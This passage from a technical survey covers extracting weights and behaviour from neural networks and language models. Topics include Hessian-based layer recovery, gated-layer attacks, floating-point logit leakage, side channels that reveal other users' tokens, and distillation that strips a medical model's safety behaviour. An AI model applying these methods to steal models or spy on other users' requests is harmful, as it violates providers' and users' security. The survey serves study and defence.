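queries. For d = 64 this is 8,193. Each query returns all the layer's outputs, so the same responses give a Hessian for every output, and the attacker can add these together in random proportions to get more mixtures without further queries.

To find the directions, a program starts with random unit vectors. It uses regression to fit coefficients that bring mixtures of these vectors close to the measured Hessians, then adjusts the vectors and coefficients together to improve the match. The search can get stuck, so Hasan and Vassilev ran it from three random starting points and kept the result with the best match, which an attacker can measure without knowing the true weights.

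They tested the attack on small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. Each had four layers, and each feed-forward layer had 64 inputs and 128 hidden units. To score a recovered direction, they computed the cosine of the angle between it and the true one, ignoring the sign, so that a perfect match scores 1. For one model of each type, the number of mixtures had a large effect on the share of directions scoring at least 0.90:

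| Mixtures | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 35.9% |
| 16 | 86.7% | 92.2% |
| 32 | 88.3% | 94.5% |

Four mixtures give only 8,320 equations for 8,576 unknowns. The program could match the Hessians closely with the wrong directions, so a close match doesn't prove that the attack has succeeded.

The attack used 16 mixtures from a single set of 8,193 queries and was tested on three independently trained GELU models and three independently trained SiLU models. The average score was 0.919 for GELU, with 86.7% of the directions reaching 0.90, and 0.940 for SiLU, with 91.1% reaching 0.90. When the attack was applied to all four feed-forward layers of one GELU model, between 81% and 91% of the directions in each layer reached 0.90.

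These copies are much less accurate than the ReLU extractions, which had errors around 10⁻⁹. A cosine of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. Better measurements alone would not help much, since exact Hessians computed from the true weights raised one GELU model's average cosine only from 0.920 to 0.934.

### Building a substitute layer

The Hessians give the directions of the incoming weights but not their lengths or signs, nor the biases or outgoing weights. To find these, Hasan and Vassilev kept the recovered directions fixed and trained everything else on 12,000 pairs of inputs and outputs from the layer. They took the inputs from the model's processing of real images, so this step also requires access to naturally occurring internal vectors.

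They then replaced the last of the original classifier's four feed-forward layers with the substitute. With GELU, the modified classifier chose the same label as the original on 92.8% of test images, and its accuracy was 1.24 percentage points lower. With SiLU, the two agreed on 95.0% of test images, and accuracy was 0.57 percentage points lower.

Agreement this high doesn't necessarily mean the recovered directions were good. The rest of the classifier was unchanged, and the training could have compensated for poor directions. A comparison with substitutes built on random directions would show how much the recovered ones contributed, but the main results don't include one. After matching the substitute's hidden units to those of the original, the researchers found average correlations of 0.71 for GELU and 0.81 for SiLU, so the internal activity matched less closely than the labels.

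### Rounding, noise and larger layers

Rounding the outputs looks like an effective defence at first, because the attacker divides small differences by δ². With a step of 0.01, rounding to four decimal places can change an estimated second derivative by as much as 2. With a step of 0.3, the largest possible change is about 0.002. Larger steps make the formula itself less accurate, but the attacker can look for a compromise. Hasan and Vassilev measured the average score for one GELU model with rounded outputs and with random noise of standard deviation 0.0001:

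| Step | Rounded outputs | Noisy outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.326 | 0.330 |
| 0.10 | 0.690 | 0.403 |
| 0.20 | 0.914 | 0.751 |
| 0.30 | 0.919 | 0.908 |

The scores in the first row are about what random directions would get in 64 dimensions after the best possible matching. With a step of 0.3, the attack works almost as well as with exact outputs. The attacker can try several steps and keep the one that gives the closest match to the Hessians, though each step tried takes another 8,193 queries. Stronger noise might still stop the attack, but it would also distort the outputs for legitimate users.

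The number of queries grows with the square of the input size. For a layer with d = 4,096, one set would take about 33.6 million queries. A unit whose activation is nearly linear at the chosen point contributes almost nothing to the Hessian, so the attacker may need sets of queries at several points.

The point where queries enter the model also matters. A residual connection causes no difficulty, because it adds a linear term whose second derivatives are zero. But LayerNorm has curvature of its own, so an attacker who sends queries in before it measures a combination of its curvature and the layer's. Hasan and Vassilev avoid this problem by sending vectors in after LayerNorm.

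### Gated layers from language models

Hasan and Vassilev leave extracting the gated feed-forward layers used in many current language models as an open problem. In these layers, each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the inputs, applies the activation function to the first, called the gate, and multiplies the result by the second. Shi and Fu published an attack on such layers in the same month and tested it on layers from open language models.

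Their attack compares the outputs at x and −x. It relies on the identity SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z, which also holds for GELU and ReLU. Take a unit whose gate sum is 2 and whose other sum is 3. SiLU(2) is 1.762 and SiLU(−2) is −0.238, so the unit's output is 5.285 at x and 0.715 at −x. The outputs add up to 6, the product of the two sums, and differ by 4.570. If all the gate weights had the opposite sign, the outputs would be −0.715 and −5.285. They would now add up to −6 but still differ by 4.570. The attacker can therefore use differences to study a unit without knowing the sign of its gate, and sums to find the sign afterwards. The full attack has four steps:

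1. Estimate Hessians and search them for the directions of the gate weights. Shi and Fu don't prove that the search finds only true directions, but they checked the results against the published weights.
2. Use the differences to find the length of each gate vector and the strength of the rest of the unit. If these are c and C, small inputs reveal c²C and large inputs reveal cC. With c = 2 and C = 3, the attacker obtains 12 and 6, and dividing them gives c.
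3. Use the sums to find the signs, which requires solving only linear equations.
4. Refine all the weights together.

Measuring all 64 Hessians completely would take 268 million queries for a layer with 1,024 inputs, so Shi and Fu recover the weights for the first 192 inputs and then extend the solution to the others in stages. Including the final refinement, this took 28.5 million queries for three of the layers they tested.

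With the layers running in 64-bit arithmetic, they obtained these results:

| Model | Layers | Hidden units | Part recovered | Median output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6 | 3,072 | All 1,024 inputs, 128 outputs | 0.000004% to 0.0009% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 8,192 | 256 of 2,048 inputs, 128 outputs | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1 | 6,912 | All 1,152 inputs and outputs | 0.5% |

In the Llama test, every recovered gate direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99993 with the true one, a far closer match than in the vision transformers.

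Shi and Fu also tried to recover the exact stored weights. Each hidden unit in a gated layer has one free scale factor, shared between the second sum and the outgoing weights. The developer's 16-bit storage format allows only certain values, so the right scale should leave the weights close to allowed values. Finding one number per unit is much easier than finding the unknown matrix needed to recover the output projection matrix. When they extended the Llama test to 512 inputs, 81.1% of the recovered weights matched the stored weights exactly.

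The results were worse when the layers ran at the lower precision that models normally use. In four tests with 16-bit and 32-bit formats, the median output error ranged from 0.3% to 4.6%, and no recovered layer matched the stored weights exactly.

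## Obstacles to recovering a whole language model

The last-layer attack works on commercial models but yields only one matrix. The component attacks reach inner layers, but they need block-level access. No published attack appears to have combined the two, or to have recovered even a second layer of a language model that accepts only tokens.

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues listed five reasons why attacks on small ReLU networks didn't carry over to production language models. These models accept only tokens, use other activation functions, contain parts such as attention and normalisation, are far larger, and return outputs of limited precision. The component attacks have since weakened the second and third reasons, because they can handle smooth activations and single attention heads, but the other three still apply.

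Carlini and colleagues also considered whether their attack could extend to an entire model. They answered "Probably not", at least not directly, because of the model's non-linear steps, but they hoped that new kinds of attack might do better.

### From W·G to the final hidden state

An attacker who has W·G can recover the final hidden state behind any new logit vector, up to G. In the toy model with h = 2, the logits (4, 3, 7, 1) gave the coordinates (1, 1), which are the true state (4, 3) multiplied by the inverse of G. The attacker can also do this for each position in a text by sending one more token each time, because later tokens don't affect the states at earlier positions.

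These states are the outputs of the last layer, so it might seem possible to repeat the attack one layer down. Leaving attention aside, that layer computes

g = N(x + D·φ(U·N(x)))

where x is the state that enters the feed-forward network, U and D are the network's two matrices, φ is the activation function and N is normalisation. The attacker knows g up to G, but doesn't know x, U or D.

The attack on W succeeded without knowing W's inputs because W turns h numbers into tens of thousands of logits. The logits therefore lie in a small subspace whose position depends only on W. The layer below turns h numbers into h numbers, so its outputs can fill the whole space whatever its weights are, and there is no smaller subspace to measure.

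Suppose h is 1 and the attacker finds final states of 6 and 12 for two prompts. A layer could have produced these by doubling inputs of 3 and 6 or by tripling inputs of 2 and 4. More prompts don't help the attacker tell which, because each new output comes with a new unknown input.

The earlier layers compute a later layer's inputs from tokens that the attacker chose, which limits what those inputs can be. But to use this limit, the attacker must solve for every layer at once, through all the non-linear steps.

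Recovering the weights is much easier when the intermediate values are visible. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacks a form of encrypted inference in which the customer's computer calculates the non-linear steps. The customer therefore receives the activations that enter and leave each matrix, but in shuffled order. Two nearly identical activation vectors are enough to undo the shuffling, because their entries can be matched by value. If one arrives as (0.2, 1.5, −0.7) and the other as (1.51, −0.69, 0.21), then 0.2 matches 0.21, 1.5 matches 1.51, and −0.7 matches −0.69.

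Once the entries match, recovering each matrix only requires solving linear equations. Li and colleagues spent about $1 on queries to recover weights of GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, up to the order of rows and columns, with errors between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². A text API does not give its customers this kind of access to the layers.

### Token inputs

The attacks on ReLU networks and feed-forward layers rely on tiny changes that an attacker can't make through a prompt, because replacing " time" with " midnight" swaps one fixed embedding for another. Li and colleagues had the same difficulty, since different prompts don't produce nearly identical activations, so they used small random rounding errors in the encryption protocol instead.

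An attacker has plenty of possible prompts, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion prompts of two tokens and 10¹⁵ of three. The single-head attack by Bhattamishra and colleagues could even work with a fixed set of input vectors, if the attacker knew them and could read the head's output. An input of two known vectors x₁ and x₂ reveals the value of (x₁ − x₂)ᵀMx₂, which gives a linear equation in the unknown matrix M. Tens of thousands of sufficiently varied embeddings would supply enough equations.

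In a real model, the embeddings are usually unknown too. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix for the embeddings and for W, so the last-layer attack reveals their embeddings up to G. The attacker still can't read any individual head's output.

Token inputs therefore rule out methods that need derivatives, but they don't make recovery impossible in principle. There is also no proof that token inputs are enough for recovery. Konda's identifiability theorem for attention stacks, for example, depends on moving tokens apart by arbitrarily small amounts.

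### Errors that grow with depth

In a layer-by-layer attack, errors in the recovered layers carry over to the next one. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, prove a bound on the resulting error for networks with ReLU or similar activations. Their attacker estimates the direction of a unit's weights from a set of linear equations. If θ is the angle between the estimated and true directions, then

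sin θ ≤ 2ε/δ

Here ε is the total error in the equations, and δ, the smallest positive singular value of the exact equations, measures how firmly they fix the direction. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the estimate is within 12 degrees of the truth. If δ is instead 0.001, the bound on the sine of the angle is 2, which guarantees nothing because a sine never exceeds 1.

Errors in earlier layers increase ε, and a network that shrinks some directions much more than others can make δ small. Researchers first demonstrated a complete label-only attack on a constructed network that avoided this second problem because, as Ito and colleagues point out, its hidden weight matrices were orthogonal. When all units in the earlier layers are on, such matrices scale every direction equally, which is not generally true of trained weights.

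Biswas and colleagues had trouble recovering deeper layers even though their attack had access to gradients, hidden activations and the target's true weights. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic network, they recovered no units with ReLU and 51 to 57 with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero. Leaky ReLU didn't have this advantage in every layer or network.

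*ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, a 2026 paper on attackers who measure a device's power consumption, reports a similar pattern. Extracting VGG-11, an image classifier with 11 layers, took 20,000 power recordings, but 200,000 weren't enough to extract all of ResNet-18, which has 21 layers. The attack recovered the bits of the first layers' weights with high accuracy and then failed. The attacker can tell where the attack fails because the best guess for a weight no longer stands out clearly from the other guesses.

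In the 2020 attack on ReLU networks, errors grew a hundredfold between the first two layers. If they grew that much with every layer, an attacker who began with 16 correct digits would have none left after eight layers, and LLaMA 65B has 80. Refining each layer can prevent this, so depth mainly increases the number of queries an attack needs, unless the outputs are too coarse for refinement to work.

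### Rounding and noise in serving

Rounding hides small differences in a single response, but an attacker can often reveal them by shifting the value by known amounts. Suppose an API rounds to whole numbers and the true value is 0.43. With 0.05 added, the API still returns 0, and with 0.1 added it returns 1, so the value must lie between 0.40 and 0.45. An attacker can use logit biases to shift the logits in this way. For inner layers, the attacker would instead have to find prompts whose values fall on different sides of a rounding threshold.

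Rounding can also reveal information that exact arithmetic would hide. Computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, use this to recover, from token choices, the constant shared by all the logits, which the probabilities don't determine.

Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits. One model gives tokens A and B the logits 9 and 8, while another gives them 8 and 7, so the probabilities are the same. The attacker adds a bias of 1 to A and 2.04 to B:

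| | A after bias | B after bias, exact | B after rounding | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10.0 | 10.04 | 10.0 | A, if the software breaks ties in its favour |
| Second model | 9.00 | 9.04 | 9.04 | B |

With real 32-bit numbers, the attack needs at most 52 queries to recover two logits exactly, if the attacker knows a suitable range for them. Chen and Gong combined this with relative logits to extract a small model's complete 512 × 64 output projection matrix, up to G, from token choices alone. They also describe a defence that subtracts the largest logit from all the others before adding the biases.

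Their proof assumes that a prompt produces exactly the same logits every time. Always choosing the most likely token doesn't guarantee this, because the logits may vary. Finlayson and colleagues, for instance, saw OpenAI's API alternate between slightly different copies of a model.

Other customers' requests can also cause variation. Servers often process several requests in one batch, and some choose the grid for rounding internal values while the model runs. If all values lie between −1 and 1, an 8-bit grid has steps of about 0.008. If one request contains a value of 10, the steps grow to about 0.08 for every request sharing the grid. *Quantamination* (2026) describes an attack that uses such effects to work out the tokens in someone else's request, with at least 99.6% accuracy on three small language models.

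Other customers' requests add noise to an attacker's measurements. If the noise is independent each time, averaging n responses reduces it by a factor of √n, so an attacker can make it a thousand times smaller by paying for a million repetitions of every query. But averaging doesn't remove an error that always has the same sign, and no number of queries can recover a weight whose effect is lost to rounding on every prompt.

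### Expert routing and unknown architecture

Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which a layer contains many feed-forward networks and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If a layer has 128 experts and uses 8 for each token, a token's path through that layer carries no information about the weights of the other 120. The attacker therefore needs prompts that reach every expert in every layer, but cannot see which experts the router chooses.

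Routing also makes the output jump when a small change in the hidden state switches a token to another expert. These jumps would interfere with methods that measure derivatives, but they might help to reveal the router's weights, much as bends in the output reveal the weights of a ReLU unit. The component attacks of 2026 all targeted layers without routing, so there is little evidence about how much harder routing would make recovery.

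Those attacks also assumed that the attacker knew the architecture, which providers often keep secret. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated it from an API that returns only the chosen token and its logprob. Without logit bias, an attacker sees a token's logprob only when the model chooses that token. They therefore searched for strange prompts, made of characters such as Braille and emoji, that spread the probability over many tokens. They sampled outputs for each prompt until the same large set of tokens had appeared for every prompt. The resulting table of logprobs can be used to estimate roughly how many independent directions the model's outputs have.

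To estimate the number of layers and weights, they measured how long the model took to produce its first token. They tested the method on 32 open models:

| Property | Average error |
|---|---|
| Hidden dimension, all models | 23% |
| Hidden dimension, mixture-of-experts models | 9% |
| Number of layers and number of weights, models with at least 3 billion weights | About 53% |

The estimated hidden dimension was exactly right for 4 of the 32 models and within 10% for 12. For models with billions of weights, Ellis and colleagues needed more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at $1 per million.

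Estimates like these leave few possibilities to test. If the true hidden dimension is 4,096 and the estimate might be off by 23% either way, only 15 multiples of 128 lie in that range. An attacker with a working method for recovering the rest of the model could try each of them, so keeping the architecture secret adds work but doesn't make recovery impossible.

### How much information the outputs carry

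The outputs also might not contain enough information to determine all the weights. The following count is simple arithmetic, not a published result. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each contains 560 billion bits. If its hidden dimension is 8,192, a full logit vector has 8,192 independent numbers. At 16 bits per number, each query returns at most 131,072 bits, so the attacker needs at least about 4.3 million queries.

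Less informative interfaces raise the minimum. *What do your logits know?* describes the top 20 values as what many leading APIs exposed in early 2026. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the minimum for each interface is:

| What a query returns | Most bits per query | Fewest queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full logit vector | 131,072 | 4.3 million |
| Top 20 tokens with 16-bit logprobs | About 650 | 860 million |
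| Chosen token only | 16.6 | 34 billion |

Even the last figure is affordable with a large budget. At two tokens per query, it comes to 68 billion tokens, about a third of what Ellis and colleagues needed to estimate the size of a model.

These minimums treat every weight as independent, with all 256 values equally likely. Trained weights have more structure than that, and many weight settings compute the same function, so the true amount of missing information is smaller. The minimums also assume that no response repeats anything the attacker already knows. Real responses overlap heavily, and the last digits of a logit may be noise, so each response supplies less new information than the count assumes.

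The count also excludes the work of turning responses into weights. Biswas and colleagues warn that the number of bits in a response is only an upper limit on its information and doesn't by itself establish how many queries are needed to recover the parameters. Still, the limit is so high that a lack of information alone doesn't rule out full recovery.

### Hardness results

Recovering a model's weights may be impractical even if its outputs contain all the necessary information. A cipher's outputs, for example, may determine its key, but finding the key would take far too long.

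Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, prove that beyond a certain fixed depth, no efficient algorithm can learn every ReLU network, even if it can query any real-valued input, provided either of two standard cryptographic assumptions is true. The result covers more than weight recovery, because even predicting the outputs with a small average error on random inputs is too hard.

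The proof uses pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key. A ReLU network of fixed depth can compute such a function on binary inputs. To extend the result to real-valued inputs, Chen and colleagues build on a construction by Daniely and Vardi, in which the network converts each input to a bit according to its sign. A ReLU network's output can't jump at zero, so it can't convert inputs very close to zero correctly, and another part of the network lowers the output to 0 for such inputs. Tiny changes to an input therefore reveal no more than binary queries would.

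The difficulty of learning a network with a single hidden layer depends on whether the learner can choose its inputs. Chen and colleagues cite an efficient algorithm from 2021 that learns any such ReLU network from queries. By contrast, *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) shows that learning these networks from random inputs is hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. Someone attacking a language model has a level of control between these two cases, because they can choose the prompt but not the vectors that the model's layers receive.

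These theorems rule out an efficient method that works for every network of a given kind. The proof needs only some networks to be hard, and it uses networks built around a secret key. There is no obvious reason why training a model to predict text would produce such a network.

Nobody could train a student to predict a pseudorandom function, but students do learn to predict much of what a teacher language model will write, which is evidence that language models are mostly unlike pseudorandom functions. This doesn't make the teacher's weights easy to find, since a student can match outputs without matching weights. The hardness theorems leave open whether there is an efficient method for recovering the weights of trained transformers.

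### Fine-tuned versions of public models

Many developers fine-tune a public model, which means they continue its training on their own data. An attacker who knows which public model they started from has a much easier task.

In the simplest case, which Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues attacked in 2021, only the last layer is new, and an attacker can compute the hidden states from the public part. Suppose two prompts have hidden states (1, 2) and (3, 1), and a token's logits for them are 1 and 3. The token's weights then satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 and 3w₁ + w₂ = 3, so they are (1, 0). The public part fixes the coordinates, so there is no unknown matrix G.

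If the developer changes the inner layers as well, the public weights are no longer exact but may still be close. For small changes, the difference between the two models' logits is approximately linear in the changes to the weights, and the attacker can compute the coefficients from the public model. For example, if a model computes w²x and its public weight w is 3, a small change Δ in the weight changes the output at x = 1 by about 6Δ. If the output rises by 0.06, the attacker estimates Δ as 0.01, which is very nearly right. If it rises by 7, the estimate is 1.17, while the true change is 1.

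Some fine-tuning methods also leave few unknowns. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer adds the product of two narrow matrices to each chosen weight matrix. With a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a rank of 16, the two narrow matrices for each square weight matrix contain 131,072 numbers in total. Adapting four square matrices in each of 32 layers gives about 16.8 million unknowns. A full logit vector supplies at most 4,096 independent equations, so the attacker would need at least 4,096 prompts.

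This count shows that the problem could be small, but an attack could still fail. Many different changes to the weights may have almost the same effect on the logits, which would make the equations very sensitive to rounding. The linear approximation also becomes less accurate the longer the developer trains the model, and a heavily retrained model may be almost as hard to recover as one with no public ancestor.

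## Copying behaviour by training on outputs

In distillation, the attacker trains a model (the student) to produce outputs similar to those of the target (the teacher). This avoids most of the obstacles to weight recovery because the student's weights don't have to match the teacher's. Weight symmetries don't matter, and the attacker doesn't need to know the teacher's architecture, since the student can have fewer layers or a different design.

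### Learning from probabilities or from text

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far the student is from the goal. If the attacker has the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt, it is

KL = Σ p_T(v)·log(p_T(v)/p_S(v))

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. For the toy vocabulary of " time", " midnight" and " hill", the target gave (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and a copy gave (0.600, 0.300, 0.100). The divergence is

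0.665·log(0.665/0.600) + 0.245·log(0.245/0.300) + 0.090·log(0.090/0.100) = 0.009

If the attacker has only text, the loss for each token is −log p_S(v), where v is the token the teacher produced. The student's loss is 0.511 if that token is " time" and 2.303 if it is " hill". Averaged over the teacher's output distribution, the loss is 0.842. This is the sum of the divergence, 0.009, and the teacher's entropy (its randomness), 0.833, which doesn't depend on the student. With unlimited text from random sampling, both losses therefore lead to the same best student.

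With limited text, the attacker gets a much noisier signal. The table shows how strongly one training example pushes each of the copy's logits up or down:

| What the attacker sees | " time" | " midnight" | " hill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three probabilities | +0.065 | −0.055 | −0.010 |
| The teacher wrote " time" | +0.400 | −0.300 | −0.100 |
| The teacher wrote " midnight" | −0.600 | +0.700 | −0.100 |
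| The teacher wrote " hill" | −0.600 | −0.300 | +0.900 |

Each push on a logit is the desired probability minus the copy's current probability, where a sampled token's desired probability is 1. Averaging the last three rows, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, gives the first row, but a single draw can push a logit in the wrong direction. An attacker rarely samples the same prompt thousands of times, so training has to average out this noise across similar prompts.

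Text carries even less information when the service always returns the most likely token. A teacher with probabilities (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) would always write " time", as the toy model would. The student can learn which token is most likely but not by how much, and the loss pushes it towards giving " time" a probability of 1.

Logits also let the attacker choose which tokens the student's training emphasises. Dividing both models' logits by a temperature of 2 before computing the divergence changes the teacher's distribution to (0.506, 0.307, 0.186), which gives unlikely tokens more weight in the loss.

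### How closely students match their teachers

A student can become good at a task without matching its teacher closely. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton and colleagues studied how closely students match their teachers, which they call fidelity, separately from how well students perform on new data. They found high fidelity extremely difficult to achieve, even when they changed the training in various ways. Some changes made the students more accurate but left a large gap between the students' and teachers' probabilities.

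A student can fail to match its teacher fully even when it is just as large. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested students with the same architecture as their teachers and measured how often both gave the same top answer. Agreement always fell short of 100%. These students could have matched their teachers perfectly by having the same weights, so the shortfall must come from the training process or the data. Unlike Stanton and colleagues, the paper found that closer agreement went with a larger benefit from distillation, and it suggests that matching the teacher may explain much of the benefit on small datasets.

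For a language model, even rare disagreements add up over a text. Suppose a student and its teacher agree on the most likely token 95% of the time, and disagreements occur independently. If both always choose the most likely token, they will write the same 100-token answer only 0.6% of the time. The two answers may still mean the same thing, so the student can be useful even when its fidelity to the exact text is low.

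Training on the teacher's text also leaves the student unprepared for its own mistakes. During training, the student predicts each token from a context that the teacher wrote. When the student generates text itself, any mistake becomes part of the context for later tokens, and the training data may contain no similar contexts.

The student can differ even more from the teacher on types of prompt the attacker never used. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers copied a medical language model using only harmless prompts, and the student's safety behaviour broke down, which the paper calls "alignment collapse". A likely reason is that harmless prompts produce few refusals, so the loss contains almost no information about when to refuse. A fidelity test on ordinary medical questions would not reveal the problem.

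### Starting from a recovered output layer

An attacker can combine distillation with the last-layer attack. Hasan and Vassilev cite a 2025 paper by Gharami and colleagues, *Clone What You Can't Steal*, that pairs logit leakage with distillation. In principle, an attacker who has W·G could use it as the student's last matrix and train only the layers before it.

The attacker could then use a simpler loss. They can use W·G to recover the teacher's final hidden state up to G, and train the student to produce those h numbers directly. In the toy model with h = 2, a student that produces (1.1, 0.9) instead of (1, 1) gives the logits (3.8, 3.1, 6.9, 0.7) instead of (4, 3, 7, 1), and further training can reduce the differences.

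This saves the student from learning the last matrix, which could make training faster. But the coordinates contain the same information as the full logits, so the attacker learns nothing new about the teacher's earlier layers. The student still learns its own earlier layers through training, and even if its final hidden states matched the teacher's perfectly, that wouldn't show that those layers work like the teacher's.

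### Imitation with a guarantee

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the student will match the teacher. Theorists have designed algorithms that do guarantee this if the teacher's outputs are regular enough, but these algorithms don't recover the teacher's weights.

Imagine a model with only two tokens, A and B. Once the average logit is subtracted, B's logit is always the negative of A's, so it is enough to record the logit of A. Each row of this table is a text so far (a history), and each column is a possible continuation of that text:

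| History | Nothing added | A added | B added |
|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| History 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| History 3 | 2 | 3 | unknown |

Suppose the attacker knows that the complete table has rank 2. Row 3 must then be a combination of rows 1 and 2, and the first two columns show that it is twice row 1 minus row 2. The unknown entry is therefore −1. The attacker has predicted the model's behaviour on a new text without querying the model on that text or knowing anything about its weights.

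For a real language model, the table has a row for every possible history and a column for every pair of continuation and next token. The rank of this table is the model's logit rank. A low logit rank is a much stronger restriction than the low rank that the last-layer attack uses, because the small width of W limits only the next token's logits, while the larger table also covers predictions many tokens later.

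Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, measured parts of this table for several open models. The largest parts had about 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations, with the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation. They found that the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α = 0.536 for OLMo-7b. If α is above 1/2, a fixed rank is enough for any chosen relative error, however large the table becomes. If α is below 1/2, the rank needed for a small error grows in proportion to the table.

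The exponent stayed about the same for smaller parts of the table, which suggests that the pattern continues in larger ones. Most of the models had exponents only slightly above 1/2, though, and nobody can compute the table for all possible texts. The models included Mamba-1.4b, which isn't a transformer, so the structure doesn't seem to depend on attention. It does depend on training, since an untrained OLMo-1b had an exponent of about 0.374.

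Golowich and colleagues then used the structure to generate text. For each of 50 target prompts, they found a combination of other prompts whose rows in the table added up to approximately the target's row. To generate each of 15 tokens, they appended the text written so far to those other prompts and combined the logits that OLMo-1b gave for them. These predictions were closer to the model's real ones than those of an earlier training checkpoint. When they chose the combination using only next-token logits, the first token was good but later ones were much worse. This method queries the original model for every token, so it isn't an independent copy.

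### How the algorithms build a copy

To build an independent copy, the algorithms store a limited set of basis histories for each text length. The copy generates each token by representing the current text as a combination of these histories, combining their stored outputs in the same way, and drawing the token from the result. It then represents the longer text using the basis histories for the next length.

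Errors can grow quickly in this process. If every change of basis multiplies an error by ten, an error of one millionth reaches 1 after six tokens. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, solved this problem for a related table whose entries are the probabilities of whole continuations given a history. After each token, their algorithm replaces the current combination with the closest one in KL divergence among those with limited coefficients, which stops the errors from multiplying.

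The attacker chooses a history and receives a random continuation, so ordinary sampled text is enough. If the table of probabilities has rank S, the algorithm will, with high probability, produce a copy within any chosen total variation distance of the target. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in S, the vocabulary size, the text length and the inverse of the permitted error. The distance is measured over complete texts, which is a far stricter standard than agreement on single tokens. If it is 0.01, the two models' probabilities for any set of texts differ by at most 0.01.

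The result covers every hidden Markov model, an older type of language model that moves at random between a fixed number of hidden states. But the measurements on modern models show low rank in the logits, which doesn't imply low rank in the probabilities.

Sampled text may also hide differences that matter when an algorithm combines logits. Suppose two histories give the two tokens logits of (40, 0) and (40, 20). The second token's probability is below three in a billion in both cases, so a thousand samples would almost certainly look the same, though an attacker who can see the logits could tell the cases apart. If the algorithm later divides both rows by 40, they become (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), and the second token's probabilities become 0.269 and 0.378.

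Golowich and colleagues therefore assume that each query returns the full vector of logprobs. For models with logit rank exactly d, they prove that an attacker can build a close copy using a number of queries polynomial in d, the vocabulary size, the text length and the inverse of the error. The copy has a hidden state of d numbers. Each new token selects a matrix that multiplies this state, and another matrix followed by a softmax converts the state into next-token probabilities. Any model with logit rank d can be written in this form, whatever its architecture.

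Real models have low logit rank only approximately. Golowich, Liu and Shetty analyse this case in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025). They couldn't reuse Liu and Moitra's correction because it is no longer clear how to compute it efficiently for logits. Instead, each time their copy generates a token, it solves for the coefficients at all positions together, keeping every coefficient between −2 and 2.

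The algorithm also can't store every possible continuation, so it starts with a few and tests whether its combinations predict the target's logits on others. If a prediction is wrong, it adds that continuation and starts again. Each failure adds a direction that the stored continuations had missed, which can happen only about d times per position in a table of rank d.

### What the guarantee assumes

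The theorem for approximate rank requires the approximation error to fall as 1/d^C, where d is the rank and C is a sufficiently large constant. Golowich and colleagues measured the error for OLMo2-1b, using histories and continuations of 1 to 20 tokens and ranks from 5 to 500, and found that it fell as about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to this model. They acknowledge the difference in exponents but still regard low logit rank as a reasonable approximation of modern models.

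They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000 and the prompt "Once upon a time", the copy wrote about a baby bear who was upset "but he still soundly looked down the newspaper". The grammar is mostly right, but two sample stories don't show how closely the copy matched the target.

Low rank doesn't necessarily mean a small copy either. With a hidden state of 4,000 numbers, each token's matrix would have 16 million entries, about twice the number of weights in the whole target.

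The ability to choose queries is essential to these results. Even a model with a logit rank of 2 can produce random bits followed by a last bit that usually shows whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of ones, but is sometimes wrong at random. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can learn the subset from random texts. An attacker who chooses queries and sees logits can find the subset by changing one earlier bit at a time and checking whether the prediction for the last bit flips.

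The hardness results for ReLU networks use pseudorandom functions, which can't be learned efficiently even with chosen queries. A model that computes such a function can't have low logit rank, because the copying algorithm could then learn the function and break the cryptography. Low logit rank is therefore a plausible reason why trained models could be easier to imitate than the worst case, but it's unclear how much easier, because the improvement with rank is slow.

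### Distillation campaigns in 2026

Commercial distillation, as AI companies describe it, relies on large amounts of text and has no such guarantee. The most detailed public accounts come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using its Claude models to train their own. According to Anthropic, they generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

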